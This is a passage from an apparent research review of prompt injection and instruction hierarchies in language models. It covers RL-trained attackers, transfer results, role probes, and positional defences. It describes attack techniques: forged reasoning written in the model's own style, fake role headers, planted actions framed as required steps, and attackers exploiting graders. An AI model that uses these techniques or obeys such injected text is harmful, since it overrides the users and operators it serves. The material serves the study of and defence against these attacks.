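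Finally, an attacker may be counted as successful for exploiting a weakness in the grader instead of the model, as Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) warn in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They trained jailbreak attackers against GPT-4 Turbo. With the simplest reward, a score from an automatic content filter, the attacker succeeded 96% of the time according to the filter. When they checked whether the replies did what each attack's specific goal required, the success rate was zero. AgentDojo reduces this risk by checking what changed, such as whether money moved. *PISmith*'s 13 benchmarks are more exposed, because a language model decides whether each reply follows the main intent of the planted task.

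### Weaknesses unrelated to authority

An agent that obeys a planted instruction fails to follow the intended instruction hierarchy, but the attack may have worked without making the text look authoritative.

Some of RL-Hammer's attacks don't seem to work that way. The published example against Meta-SecAlign-8B mostly asks for a direct answer without an explanation, and it doesn't name a speaker or forge an earlier turn. Attacks from that training run succeeded 98% of the time. Perhaps a demand for brevity makes the model more likely to call a tool at once instead of discussing the request, but nobody has isolated the effect. The example against GPT-4o, by contrast, invites the model to assume it has heard the request before, which does resemble imitating an earlier turn.

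The method also works when there is no ranking of sources to subvert. Wen and colleagues used it to train jailbreak attackers, whose requests arrive as ordinary user messages, and reached success rates of 99% against GPT-4o and 97% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A high success rate against a tool-using agent could come from the same general skill at getting models to comply.

### What transfer can show

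If two models had the same instruction priorities, one might expect the same attacks to work on both. The table gives some of Wen and colleagues' transfer results on InjecAgent, as percentages. Every attacker trained on the easy Llama model, and the one in the first row trained only on that model.

| Attacker trained on | Meta-SecAlign-8B | Meta-SecAlign-70B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 4 Sonnet |
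|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B only | 43 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 98 | 99 | 41 | 11 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 70 | 94 | 98 | 1 | 56 | 38 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 40 | 63 | 80 | 63 | 72 | 18 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 17 | 97 | 63 | 0 | 92 | 10 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27 | 45 | 89 | 26 | 0 | 24 | 77 |

The paper reports at least 80% on every target in its text, but its table lists 72% for GPT-5 and 77% for Claude 4 Sonnet, even with attackers trained on those models.

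The table can't give a single measure of how similar two models' priorities are, because the apparent similarity depends on the attacker. The attacker trained on Meta-SecAlign-8B reached 99% on the 70-billion-parameter version and 11% on GPT-4o, which suggests that the two SecAlign models have priorities in common that GPT-4o lacks. They share a defence method and a family of base models, and either could leave both with the same gap. But the attacker trained on GPT-4o reached 70% on the larger SecAlign model and only 14% on the smaller one.

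Transfer also depends heavily on direction. The attacker trained on GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time on GPT-4o, while the one trained on GPT-4o succeeded 1% of the time on GPT-5. Shared priorities would be mutual, so a difference in robustness explains the gap more easily, because an attack strong enough for GPT-5 may be more than strong enough for GPT-4o. In the full table, no attacker trained on other models exceeded 1% on GPT-5. GPT-5 might rank sources differently from all of those models, or it might respond to the same signals but only when the attack is stronger. The failures are consistent with both explanations. Success on GPT-4o-mini is weak evidence of shared priorities, because every attacker except the Llama-only one succeeded on it at least 41% of the time.

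The most informative results are therefore those that general robustness can't explain. For example, the attackers trained on GPT-4o and on Gemini had similar success rates on GPT-4o-mini (94% and 97%) but very different ones on Meta-SecAlign-70B (70% and 17%). Something in the GPT-4o attacker's approach works better against the SecAlign model. It could be a signal of authority that both GPT-4o and the SecAlign model respond to, or just a turn of phrase.

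Even this may reveal little about the models, since each attacker tends to settle on one template and another run might have settled on a different one. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr trained both AutoInject and RL-Hammer on GPT-5-nano and tested the resulting attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using eight new combinations of user task and planted task. AutoInject succeeded 55.8% of the time and RL-Hammer never did, although both used the same source and destination models. In a second test, with one planted banking task and sixteen user tasks, AutoInject succeeded 1.7% of the time. A transfer rate evidently depends on the attacker and the tasks as well as on the two models.

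### How much does a strategy prove?

A small calculation shows why the attacker's habits matter so much. Let H be the hypothesis that a target gives special authority to text framed as a required step, and let E be the observation that an attacker converged on that framing. Bayes' rule gives

odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The fraction at the end, the likelihood ratio, compares how often the attacker would converge on the framing if H were true with how often it would if H were false. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and the prior probability of H is 50%.

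| Invented attacker | P(E given H) | P(E given not H) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H after E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior preference | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% |
| Favours the framing against any target | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% |
| Equally likely to be either kind | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |

The second attacker almost always produces the strategy, so its appearance is not evidence about the model's instruction priorities. The strategy may still succeed often, since a persistent attacker can find some wording that works for other reasons.

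More runs of the same attacker don't solve the problem. Suppose we don't know which of the two kinds of attacker we have, and all ten of its runs converge on the framing. An attacker that favours the framing would do this with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, whether or not H is true. An attacker without the preference would do it about 0.6% of the time if H were true, and almost never if H were false. The likelihood ratio is then (0.349 + 0.006) / 0.349, or about 1.02, down from 1.5 for a single run, because ten matching runs are mostly evidence that the attacker favours the framing.

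An estimate of P(E | not H) would help, but getting one requires changing the attacker or the target. The instructions in *PISmith* make that probability high for the required-step strategy. An attacker that reached the same strategy despite instructions favoring other strategies would provide much better evidence.

### Tests that separate the explanations

One test is to run several attackers on the same target. If attackers with different starting models, instructions and feedback all reach the same strategy, a shared habit is a less likely explanation, especially if some of the attackers are people. The attackers may also share an environment and grader, so those have to vary too. The absence of a strategy is weaker evidence, because an automated attacker may have failed to find it. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues found that an automated search succeeded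 69% of the time, while human attackers, taken together, succeeded every time.

Another approach is to run one attacker against several targets. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to attack a sequence of increasingly robust OpenAI models, keeping the instructions and training tasks the same. The instructions asked for an attack that overrode the agent's task and sounded authoritative and urgent. Against GPT-4o-mini, the attacker learned to do this, cancelling the user's task in capital letters. Against GPT-5-nano, it kept the user's task and added the planted action as a required first step, though it still threatened a system failure. After further training against GPT-5.6 Luna and then GPT-5.6 Terra, it dropped most of the pressure and restated the user's request with one extra step.

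This is the best evidence here that the target shapes the strategy, because the attacker moved away from what its instructions asked for. It is still limited. Yin, Jin and colleagues show the change on a single task. The Luna and Terra attackers also inherited the required step from the GPT-5-nano stage, so the only independent contrast is between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano. The researchers' explanation is that robust models learn to reject text that openly contradicts the user. If so, the attacker may have found a gap in the target's training, which isn't necessarily something the target treats as authoritative.

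The final attacker succeeded against all six additional models. Depending on the model, at least one of ten attempts worked in 22% to 95% of test cases. This suggests that the gap is common, but success also depended on the environment. Against GPT-6 Luna, the same attacker's single attempts succeeded 48% of the time on GitHub tasks, the kind used in training, and 2% of the time on shopping tasks.

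Matched rewording tests a strategy more directly. The researcher takes a successful attack and removes only the feature that supposedly carries authority, keeping the request and the reasons for it. With forged reasoning, for instance, the researcher can keep the argument but change the style so that it no longer reads like the model's own thoughts. If the attack then works less often, the feature mattered, regardless of why the attacker chose it. The test needs many attacks and several neutral rewordings of each, because Lambda's contest showed that changing one word can make an attack fail.

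Rewording an attack can't show why a feature mattered, but internal measurements can help. If a forged user message works because the model gives it the user's authority, a role probe should classify the planted text as user text, and more strongly when the attack succeeds than when it fails. If the model correctly represents the text as tool output but still follows it, a general weakness or a mistake about the scope of the task becomes a more likely explanation.

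A researcher can then test whether the model's decision depends on its internal representation of the attack's source by altering that representation, leaving the text unchanged, and checking whether the model still obeys. Because the words, task and grader stay the same, they can't explain a change in behaviour. A damaged model might also stop obeying, so the researcher has to check that it still follows genuine instructions and that an equally large change in an unrelated direction doesn't stop it from obeying the attack. A related experiment restricts the attention through which planted text can influence the model, then trains new attackers against the restricted model to see which strategies survive.

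## Does a model tell who is speaking from the tag or from the wording?

In the open models that researchers have probed so far, a text's wording usually has more influence than its tag on which role the model's activations indicate. Ye and colleagues call it role confusion when a model internally represents text as coming from a role other than its tagged one, and they argue that this is why prompt injection works. There is good evidence that role confusion occurs, but the evidence that it makes models obey injected instructions is thinner and varies between models.

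### How role probes separate the tag from the style

A role probe trained as a classifier on real conversations could learn the style of the text instead of the tag, and its accuracy would look just as good as if it had learned the tag. This is because tag and style almost always agree in real conversations. Text in user tags is mostly questions and requests, while text in reasoning tags reads like someone working through a problem.

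Ye and colleagues avoided this by using text that belongs to no role. For each model, they sampled 250 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and placed every passage in the tags of each of the five roles. A snippet advertising a barbecue class, for example, appears in all five versions with the same words. The probe receives only the activations of the passage, not those of the tag tokens, and must predict which tag surrounds it.

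For a token with activations h at a given layer, the probability that the probe assigns to role r is

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

where w_r and b_r are the weights and constant learned for role r, and the sum runs over all the roles. CoTness is this probability for the reasoning role, after "chain of thought". Userness, Toolness, Systemness and Assistantness are the same for the other four. The researchers fitted a separate probe at each layer and mostly report the middle one.

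To see why identical text helps, suppose, as a simplification, that a token's activations are a sum, h = c + t + s, where c comes from the content, t from the tag and s from the style. In real conversations t and s change together, so the probe can use either. In the neutral passages, only t differs across the five versions, so the probe has to rely on t.

The probe could also have relied on position. Many models put their reasoning inside the assistant's turn, so the final reply always comes later in the input than the reasoning. The researchers inserted random filler of varying length to stop the probe from using position. They also accepted a probe only if it worked on neutral passages it hadn't seen and on real, correctly tagged conversations.

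### The same conversation with correct, missing and wrong tags

The main demonstration uses a short conversation in which a user asks OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the assistant's replies. When Ye and colleagues deleted every tag and ran the same text through the model again, the reasoning still averaged 83%. They then wrapped the whole conversation in user tags. The reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and 2% Userness, and the assistant's replies had 92% Assistantness and 1% Userness.

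Since the probe had learned only from tags, any reading that stays the same after the tags are removed must come from the text. When the text and tag conflicted, the probe's reading matched the text.

A single conversation about tomatoes is weak evidence, so the researchers repeated the test on four open models with 200 conversations from two public collections. They kept the human messages and had each model write its own replies. Then they put each whole conversation inside tool tags, as though it came from a web page. The percentages below are averages.

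| Model | User-style text in user tags: Userness | User-style text in tool tags: Userness | User-style text in tool tags: Toolness | Assistant-style text in tool tags: Assistantness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 | 85.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 | 93.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 | 90.4 |

Userness in the tool condition stayed between 76% and 88%, and the pattern held from the early layers to the late ones. Userness would be close to zero if the model identified the speaker from the tag alone.

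The tag does have some effect, but percentages near 100 make its size hard to see. In gpt-oss-20b, the change from 99.7% to 87.6% lowers the odds that the text is the user's from about 330 to 1 to about 7 to 1. In the other three models, the odds fall by half at most. These figures are rough because they come from averages over many tokens, but they suggest that the tag affects gpt-oss-20b more than the other models, though wording still has the larger effect.

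Ye and colleagues conclude in their extended write-up that a model has no separate features for being tagged as reasoning and sounding like reasoning, only one feature that both activate. A footnote gives a more careful version, that the two project onto the same linear direction. In the notation above, the experiments show that w · s is large, which means that style moves the activations along the direction the probe learned from tags. This shows that the two overlap, but not that the model lacks a separate feature for the tag. The five versions of each passage had the same style, so the probe was never trained to ignore style. The model might also record the tag in another direction that style doesn't affect. A researcher could look for such a direction by training a probe on text in which tag and style vary independently.

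An experiment by Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, comes close to this. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the same command in two settings, one where the user wanted it carried out and one where the user wanted it summarised. They also varied whether the command was in quotation marks, and reversed the link between quotation marks and setting between training and testing. A probe that relied on the punctuation would have failed. Theirs scored an AUROC of 0.92 on both models. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen example of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing.)

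So a model can represent whether a command is meant to be followed or only read, even when the formatting is misleading. But everything in this experiment arrived in a user message, and the request around the command determined which case applied, so we can't learn anything about tags from it. The probe may also have detected whether the model was asked to do something or summarise something, rather than any representation of where the command came from.

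### Forged reasoning as a diagnostic

A probe reading doesn't show whether a model acts on the role the probe indicates, so Ye and colleagues tested this by adding forged reasoning to user messages and tool results. If a model mistakes the forgery for its own reasoning, it should act on the conclusion without checking whether the argument makes sense.

The first test of forged reasoning used StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests. All six models complied with 0% to 4% of the requests when these came alone or with standard jailbreaks. With forged reasoning, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied more than 80% of the time, and three models from the GPT-5 family complied between 17% and 52% of the time. In a second test, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a planted command to upload a file of passwords. The command alone succeeded 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and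 at most 2% of the time on the others. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

Two variations of the harmful-request test show more about why the attack works than its high success rates do. In one, the forged reasoning justified compliance with something absurd, such as the colour of the user's shirt. These forgeries succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible justifications, so the quality of the argument hardly mattered. In the other, a language model reworded the forgeries, keeping the argument but removing the target model's reasoning style. Success fell from 61% to 10%, with a large drop on every model.

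Neither result would be convincing alone. The reworded versions state the same permission and mostly fail, which suggests that absurd reasons don't succeed merely because the models accept any stated permission, whoever gives it. And because absurd reasons work as well as plausible ones, it is hard to argue that the reworded versions fail because the rewording spoiled a persuasive argument.

The probe readings on gpt-oss-20b agree with this account. Forged reasoning in a user message averaged 79% CoTness, higher than the 68% for the model's real reasoning. The reworded versions averaged 29% CoTness and 63% Userness. CoTness started low in the forged text and rose gradually.

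Partial rewordings gave intermediate results. Changing only the pronouns lowered CoTness from 79% to 75% and success from 61% to 58%, while changing only the sentence structure lowered them to 42% and 26%. The small effect of the pronoun changes shows that having a language model edit the text doesn't break the attack by itself. However, the CoTness and success figures may not describe the same model. The paper attributes both to gpt-oss-20b, but elsewhere it puts that model's success rate above 80%, and 61% is the average over all six models.

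The behaviour could also arise because language models tend to continue a text in the way it has been going, and a text in the model's own style may be easier to continue than a paraphrase. Forged reasoning ends with a decision to comply, and the model could repeat that decision because it is the most likely continuation, without representing the reasoning as its own.

### How well measured confusion predicts success

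If role confusion drives these attacks, forged text with higher CoTness should succeed more often. Ye and colleagues tested 313 requests, each with the original and the reworded forgery, for a total of 626 attempts. They measured the CoTness of the forged text before the model had written anything. The success rate rose almost steadily from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest.

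That curve is less impressive than it looks because it pools two very different kinds of text. The original forgeries have high CoTness and succeed more than 80% of the time on this model, while the reworded ones have low CoTness and succeed about 10% of the time on average across models. Even if CoTness didn't predict which forgeries succeed within either kind, the lowest-CoTness group would still be almost entirely reworded text and the highest almost entirely original text, so the pooled curve would still run from about 10% to over 80%.

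Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who tests systems by attacking them), checked this in a replication on gpt-oss-20b, using one consumer graphics card, and described it in a post on the forum LessWrong. The main results were in the same direction as the original's, but once style was held fixed, CoTness no longer predicted which attacks would succeed. One of the role confusion paper's authors replied that CoTness probably varies too little within each style for a relationship to appear. The replication also used only 16 harmful questions, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

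Ye and colleagues' agent experiment is better designed because the planted command never changes. They wrote 212 short frames to go around it. Some stated in plain words who was speaking, some borrowed the message headers of other models' chat formats, and 30 were controls with no role signal. They then ran 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, each with a randomly chosen frame and web page, and measured Userness on the command alone. The attack's success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Claiming a role in ordinary text was enough to change how the model read the words that followed.

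Perhaps frames that name the user are just better attacks, whatever they do to Userness. To check, the researchers fitted a regression that includes both the reading and the claimed role. If p is the probability of success and U is Userness on a scale from 0 to 1, the fitted equation is

log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.16 + 6.01 U + 0.84 (if the frame claims the user) − 0.64 (if it claims a tool)

For a frame that claims to be the assistant, this gives a success rate of 28% at 20% Userness and 70% at 50% Userness. Userness therefore helps predict success even among frames that make the same claim, including those that differ only in formatting.

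*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) found a similar association when it applied the measure to different attacks on gpt-oss-20b. Successful attacks had higher Userness than blocked ones at all 12 layers examined. In the same data, however, the planted text read as more tool-like than the legitimate record next to it in 96% of samples. In Ye and colleagues' password-file test, the planted commands had averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness. Attacks evidently don't have to look more like user text than their surroundings to work, even on a model where looking more like user text helps.

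*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) adapted the probes to two newer open models and measured Systemness instead, comparing planted instructions with harmless documents. On Qwen3.6-35B, Systemness separated successful attacks from the harmless documents with an AUROC of 0.82, and failed attacks with an AUROC of 0.63. On Gemma-4-26B, the figures were 0.80 and 0.76.

They warn that wording, length or type of attack could explain the difference. The way they collected attacks could also contribute to it. To get enough successes, they added a sentence to failed attacks that presented the instruction as authoritative, then kept the ones that worked. These account for 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma and 53 of the 800 on Qwen. The added sentence could raise Systemness even if Systemness has nothing to do with success. This problem is smaller on Qwen, where the gap between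 successful and failed attacks is also larger.

### Does rewording change only the perceived role?

In the reply to Mogford, the paper's author defends the causal claim with an argument borrowed from economics. An economist who can't set a variable directly can look for something else that nudges it, called an instrument. Here the instrument Z is the frame around the command, X is the role the model perceives, and Y is whether the model obeys. In the simplest case, with two frames, the estimated effect of X on Y is

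(change in Y between frames) / (change in X between frames)

The author argues that obeying can't have caused the reading, because the model obeys after the reading is taken. Anything that influenced both would have to respond to real tags and to false claims about the speaker, and also lead to compliance. According to the author, anything that does all this is either the perceived role or part of it.

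The method works only if the frame affects obedience solely through perceived role. In a hypothetical example, a frame raises Userness by 50 points and the success rate by 40, so the estimate is 40/50, or 0.8. If 30 of those 40 points came from the frame making the command stand out from a long web page, the true effect of perceived role would be 10/50, or 0.2, but the formula would still give 0.8.

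A borrowed message header could well have such a side effect, because it separates the command from the surrounding page as well as naming a speaker. The paper's regression suggests another route. At 50% Userness, the fitted success rate is 84% for a frame that claims to come from the user and 55% for one that claims to come from a tool. If perceived role were the only route and Userness measured it perfectly, the claim should make no difference once Userness is fixed. The gap may just mean that the probe is an imperfect measure, or it may mean that the claim affects the model in some way the probe doesn't detect.

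Timing doesn't fully rule out reverse causation either. The model obeys after the reading, but a disposition to obey could form while it is still processing the command. In training, user text is what the model has to act on, so "Userness" may partly measure whether a text is to be acted on rather than who wrote it. Russinovich provides some support for this on gpt-oss-20b, where the direction that separates followed injections from resisted ones overlaps substantially with the direction that separates user text from tool text. If the probe detects a disposition to act, its success at predicting action is less surprising and reveals less about who the model takes to be speaking.

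Mogford concedes that the case is harder to make for forged reasoning, because removing the style changes many things at once. Mogford found that about 95% of the difference in activations between the original and reworded forgeries lies outside the directions that the role probe uses, and takes this as a hint that role isn't what matters. The hint is fairly weak, because the probe uses only a few of the model's thousands of dimensions. Most of the difference between almost any two texts would lie outside those few, and the model could still be acting on the remaining 5%.

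### Changing the reading without changing the words

A more direct test is to leave the text alone and alter the activations. Mogford tried this by steering gpt-oss-20b towards and away from the probe's reasoning direction. CoTness changed, but the attack success rate didn't. At first this seemed to prove that the probe only measures a correlate of the real cause.

Mogford then undermined this conclusion by testing a direction built specifically to separate successful attacks from refused ones. If any direction could change the model's behaviour, this one should have. Pushing refused attacks along it lowered the success rate from 25% to 19%, when it should have raised it, and pushing successful ones back towards refusal lowered the rate only from 75% to 62%. Steering could barely change behaviour in this set-up, so its failure with the reasoning direction means little.

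Replacing the activations of the forged text with those of its reworded version had a much larger effect, lowering the success rate from 75% to 25%. But a random disturbance of the same size lowered it just as much. When Mogford replaced only the part that the role probe reads, amplified enough to have an effect, the result was again indistinguishable from that of a random change. The experiment shows that the attack is easy to disrupt, but doesn't show whether role has anything to do with it. The paper's author similarly reports that early steering results looked good but weren't robust, and now describes the probe's directions as measurements taken downstream of the role feature, not as the feature itself.

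Russinovich got clearer results, but they differed between models. The experiments steered each model along the direction that separates user text from tool text, within the tool results that contained the attack. This changed the attack success rate on gpt-oss-20b. On Qwen3-30B, steering of the same strength had no effect, and Userness didn't predict which attacks would succeed. Steering along a different direction, fitted to the contrast between followed and resisted injections, did make attacks on Qwen less successful. Russinovich concludes that the role reading is "a model-specific correlate" of following injections.

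The Qwen result appears to come from the same model in which Ye and colleagues found that user-style text kept 76% Userness inside tool tags. Wording can therefore outweigh the tag in determining Userness, even in a model where Userness has no detectable connection with obedience. The results of the tagging experiments generalise further than the explanation of prompt injection that Ye and colleagues base on them.

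Yu and colleagues similarly tested their own role direction, which separates commands to be carried out from commands to be summarised. It distinguished hijacked from resisted runs on AgentDojo with an AUROC of 0.84 at a late layer, but editing activations along it barely changed the outcomes. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B went from 32.5% to 31.6%, about the same as with a random direction. Editing along a direction fitted to hijacked and resisted Slack runs lowered the success rate to 19.5%.

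In a simpler test, the role direction seemed to have a strong effect. The researchers took two requests, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator, and swapped only the component along the role direction. In the later layers of Qwen-2.5-7B, this changed the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of cases. At layers 8 to 16 it never did, although role was already readable there.

But both requests were real instructions from the user. If the direction carried only role, its value would have been about the same in each, and swapping the values would have changed nothing. The direction must also carry information about which tool to call. Yu and colleagues describe the swap as a test of sensitivity along the direction, not of role alone. A probe for one property can find a direction that also carries others, so changing the model's behaviour along that direction doesn't prove that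 the probed property was responsible.

A model may also have no single direction for authority. In another of their experiments, a direction fitted to simulated tool outputs lowered the success rate of attacks in those outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but it did almost nothing against attacks in Slack messages or in an agent's stored memory.

### From open models to closed ones

The probes require access to a model's activations, so all the internal evidence comes from open models. Ye and colleagues probed four, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and both of their curves relating probe readings to attack success come from gpt-oss-20b. That model may be an unusually favourable case for probing. Their extended write-up reports that a linear probe easily separated user text from assistant text in every model tested, but could separate reasoning text in fewer of them. In gpt-oss-20b, it separated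 all roles especially cleanly.

Ye and colleagues attacked six models with forged reasoning, but four of them, o4-mini and the three GPT-5 models, were closed, so we have only their behaviour to go on. Removing the reasoning style made the attack much less successful on all four, which shows that closed models are sensitive to wording too. It doesn't show that they are sensitive because they misperceive the role of the text. Ye and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier studies of the instruction hierarchy, since a model's output can't show whether it mistook the source of an instruction or identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway.

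The inference is most plausible for o4-mini. OpenAI trained both it and the gpt-oss models to reason explicitly about safety policies before answering, and forged reasoning about policy could interfere with that step. The GPT-5 models have additional safeguards and were harder to attack. The attack also succeeded on three models from other companies, 92% of the time on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% on MiniMax-M2, so the weakness isn't limited to models OpenAI trained. Greater size alone doesn't seem to remove it either, since user-style text in tool tags had almost the same Userness in gpt-oss-120b as in gpt-oss-20b.

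These experiments used models from late 2025. By June 2026, according to Ye and colleagues, the leading closed models could mostly resist forged reasoning. The researchers suspect that these models have learned to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, rather than to read the tag better. This is a guess based on how the models respond, since the researchers offer no internal measurements of the newer models. If it's right, the models still judge who is speaking by the wording and are only harder to imitate, and they may also distrust some of their own real reasoning.

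## What makes text count as a system instruction?

Wording is a strong cue for whether text is a user's request or the model's own reasoning, but system prompts have no single style. They range from a line about tone to several pages of rules and background. Experiments suggest that models also rely on the text's position in the input, the kind of task it sets, and whose authority it claims. The tag still has some effect. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) found that in some models, a forged message marker works much better when it uses the template's reserved tokens than when ordinary tokens spell out the same characters, although in Qwen3-8B the wording mattered more.

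### The kind of task

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) questioned hierarchy training because its data usually puts hostile instructions only in the lower role, so a model can do well by learning what attacks look like, regardless of who sends them. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data built using Wallace and colleagues' method. They gave it system prompts that required it to refuse certain requests, such as questions about particular investments. Then they added to either the user's message or the system prompt itself a sentence telling the model to ignore those limits.

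The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt. The original model's rates were 100% and 74%. It isn't obvious what a model should do when a system prompt contradicts itself, and the test had only 50 examples. But the training seems to have made the model less sensitive to whether the sentence came from the user or the system prompt.

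For their main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples, so that it couldn't learn to recognise attacks. Each system prompt set a task, and each user message could be read either as material for the task or as a separate request. For instance, the system prompt might ask whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user might ask what would happen if people lived forever, in which case the correct reply is "hypothetical". The researchers then tested the model as a password checker, with users trying to extract the system prompt or persuade the model to grant access without the password.

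Training raised the share of attacks that the model resisted from 4% to 33% on the two harder test sets, and from 10% or less to almost 90% on the two easier ones. In one of the remaining failures, the user asked for a grammar check of a sentence granting access, and the model checked the grammar instead of the password. System prompts had set tasks like grammar checking in training, so the model may have treated such tasks as privileged wherever they appeared. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's answers stayed largely the same, although a model that went by role should have changed them.

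Adding swapped examples to the training data, with answers that ignored the text now in the user's message, raised the resistance rate to 96% on the harder extraction set and 72% on the hijacking set.

### Distance from the start

The swapped examples left a second shortcut in place. In all the training data, the key instruction came at the start of the system prompt, whereas real system prompts often open with general remarks or background. When the researchers put harmless sentences like these before the key instruction, the model started following the user. The same sentences had much less effect when they came after it.

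To study this more closely, the researchers used a simpler test. The system prompt asked whether the user's message contained a password, and the user's message tried to make the model say a particular word. The first insertions lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to below 50%. Because the meaning of the inserted sentences might have affected the result, the researchers repeated the test with blank filler. They then added no text and instead raised the key instruction's position IDs, the numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence. This made the instruction appear further from the start, and the model also gradually stopped treating it as an instruction.

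Wang and colleagues infer that the model gave the text nearest the start the highest priority and everything after it equal priority. If general remarks came first, the key instruction would then have no more priority than the user's attack. They suspect that models are good at identifying the beginning of a text because every text in their early training has one, while few have role tags.

Their repair uses the position IDs. If the last system token has ID *k*, the first user token would normally have *k* + 1. They gave it

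*k* + 1 + *d*

with *d* set to 256 or 512, kept the normal order within each message, and fine-tuned the model on inputs numbered this way. On the original training data, this raised Llama's resistance to extraction from 33% to 62%, but its resistance to hijacking only from 33% to 37%. For Gemma-2-9B, the gains were from 70% to 92% and from 37% to 50%. Training the vectors of the tag tokens instead had almost no effect on Llama. The gap also made both models less vulnerable to inserted text, at a cost of one or two percentage points in Llama's accuracy on ordinary password checks.

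This repair makes position a more dependable cue rather than teaching the model to read tags. An attacker can't forge that cue by writing text, because the software assigns the IDs. The experiments used one system message followed by one user message, so they don't show how well the method would work in a long conversation with tool results in between.

Both shortcuts appeared in small models after brief fine-tuning on narrow data, much as a model trained with SecAlign learned to obey whichever instruction came first. Ye and colleagues found a similar dependence on position in gpt-oss-20b, which they had not fine-tuned. They removed the tags from 200 real conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted the model's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, at token 100. They then measured Systemness with their role probes.

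Systemness was close to 100% in the earliest text, which was untagged ordinary conversation, and it fell almost steadily after that. The real system prompt averaged about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. Inserting system tags had no visible effect, even around the wording most common in this model's system prompts. If the system prompt always came first in training, the model may have learned to recognise it only by its position. The researchers caution that training on system prompts differs a lot between models, so the result may not hold for others.

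The readings partly predict behaviour. In 160 prompts where system and user instructions conflicted, the ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted whether the model would follow the user's instruction with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens. Ye and colleagues suggest that fading Systemness is why system prompts lose priority as they get longer.

However, models don't always prioritize text near the start. In Kariyappa and Suh's language test, Gemma stopped following the system prompt after eight harmless exchanges, even though the prompt stayed at the start. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *LongPIBench*, a benchmark of attacks hidden in long documents, that planted text generally worked better closer to the end. When Llama-3.1-8B reviewed code, the planted text succeeded 53% of the time on the first line and 87% on the last. So although an early position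 may make text look like a system prompt, the model is more likely to act on text it has read recently.

### System messages against user messages

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often models follow the system prompt over a conflicting user message when the choice is simple and a program can check the result. They combined 100 everyday writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as English or French, all capitals or all lower case, and at least 300 words or fewer than 50. The system message contained one constraint, and the user message contained the task and the other constraint. They also swapped the two constraints, which gave 1,200 prompts in total, and used a second set with longer, more realistic wording.

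The six models followed a single constraint 75% to 91% of the time. When constraints conflicted, they followed only the system's constraint 9.6% to 45.8% of the time on average. Qwen2.5-7B scored lowest and GPT-4o-mini highest, slightly ahead of the larger GPT-4o at 40.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 29.9%. Adding a sentence to the system message requiring the model to always follow the constraint helped some models, but the best result on any set was 63.8%, for GPT-4o.

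One problem is that models favor some outputs by default. When the user's message contained both constraints and didn't state a priority, all six models tended to use lower case rather than capitals and to leave out the requested keywords. A model can therefore appear to obey the system prompt when it is only doing what it would have done anyway, so the test had to run in both directions.

Models also rarely mentioned the conflict. Llama-3.1-70B did so most often, in 20% of replies. GPT-4o mentioned it in 12%, and in those replies it almost never followed the user's constraint alone, although about half the time it satisfied neither constraint. Geng and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's hierarchy training. If so, the training affected how GPT-4o handled the conflicts it detected but did not lead it to detect many.

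### Chief executives, journals and majorities

Geng and colleagues then put both constraints in a single user message and attributed them to sources of different standing. They paired a chief executive with an intern, the journal *Nature* with a personal blog, and a majority of experts with a minority. They tested three models, and Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later ran the same comparison on two Llama models in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*. The table shows how often, as a percentage, each model followed the constraint from the higher-standing source for the short prompts.

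| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | Journal over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 42.1 | 47.5 | 44.3 |
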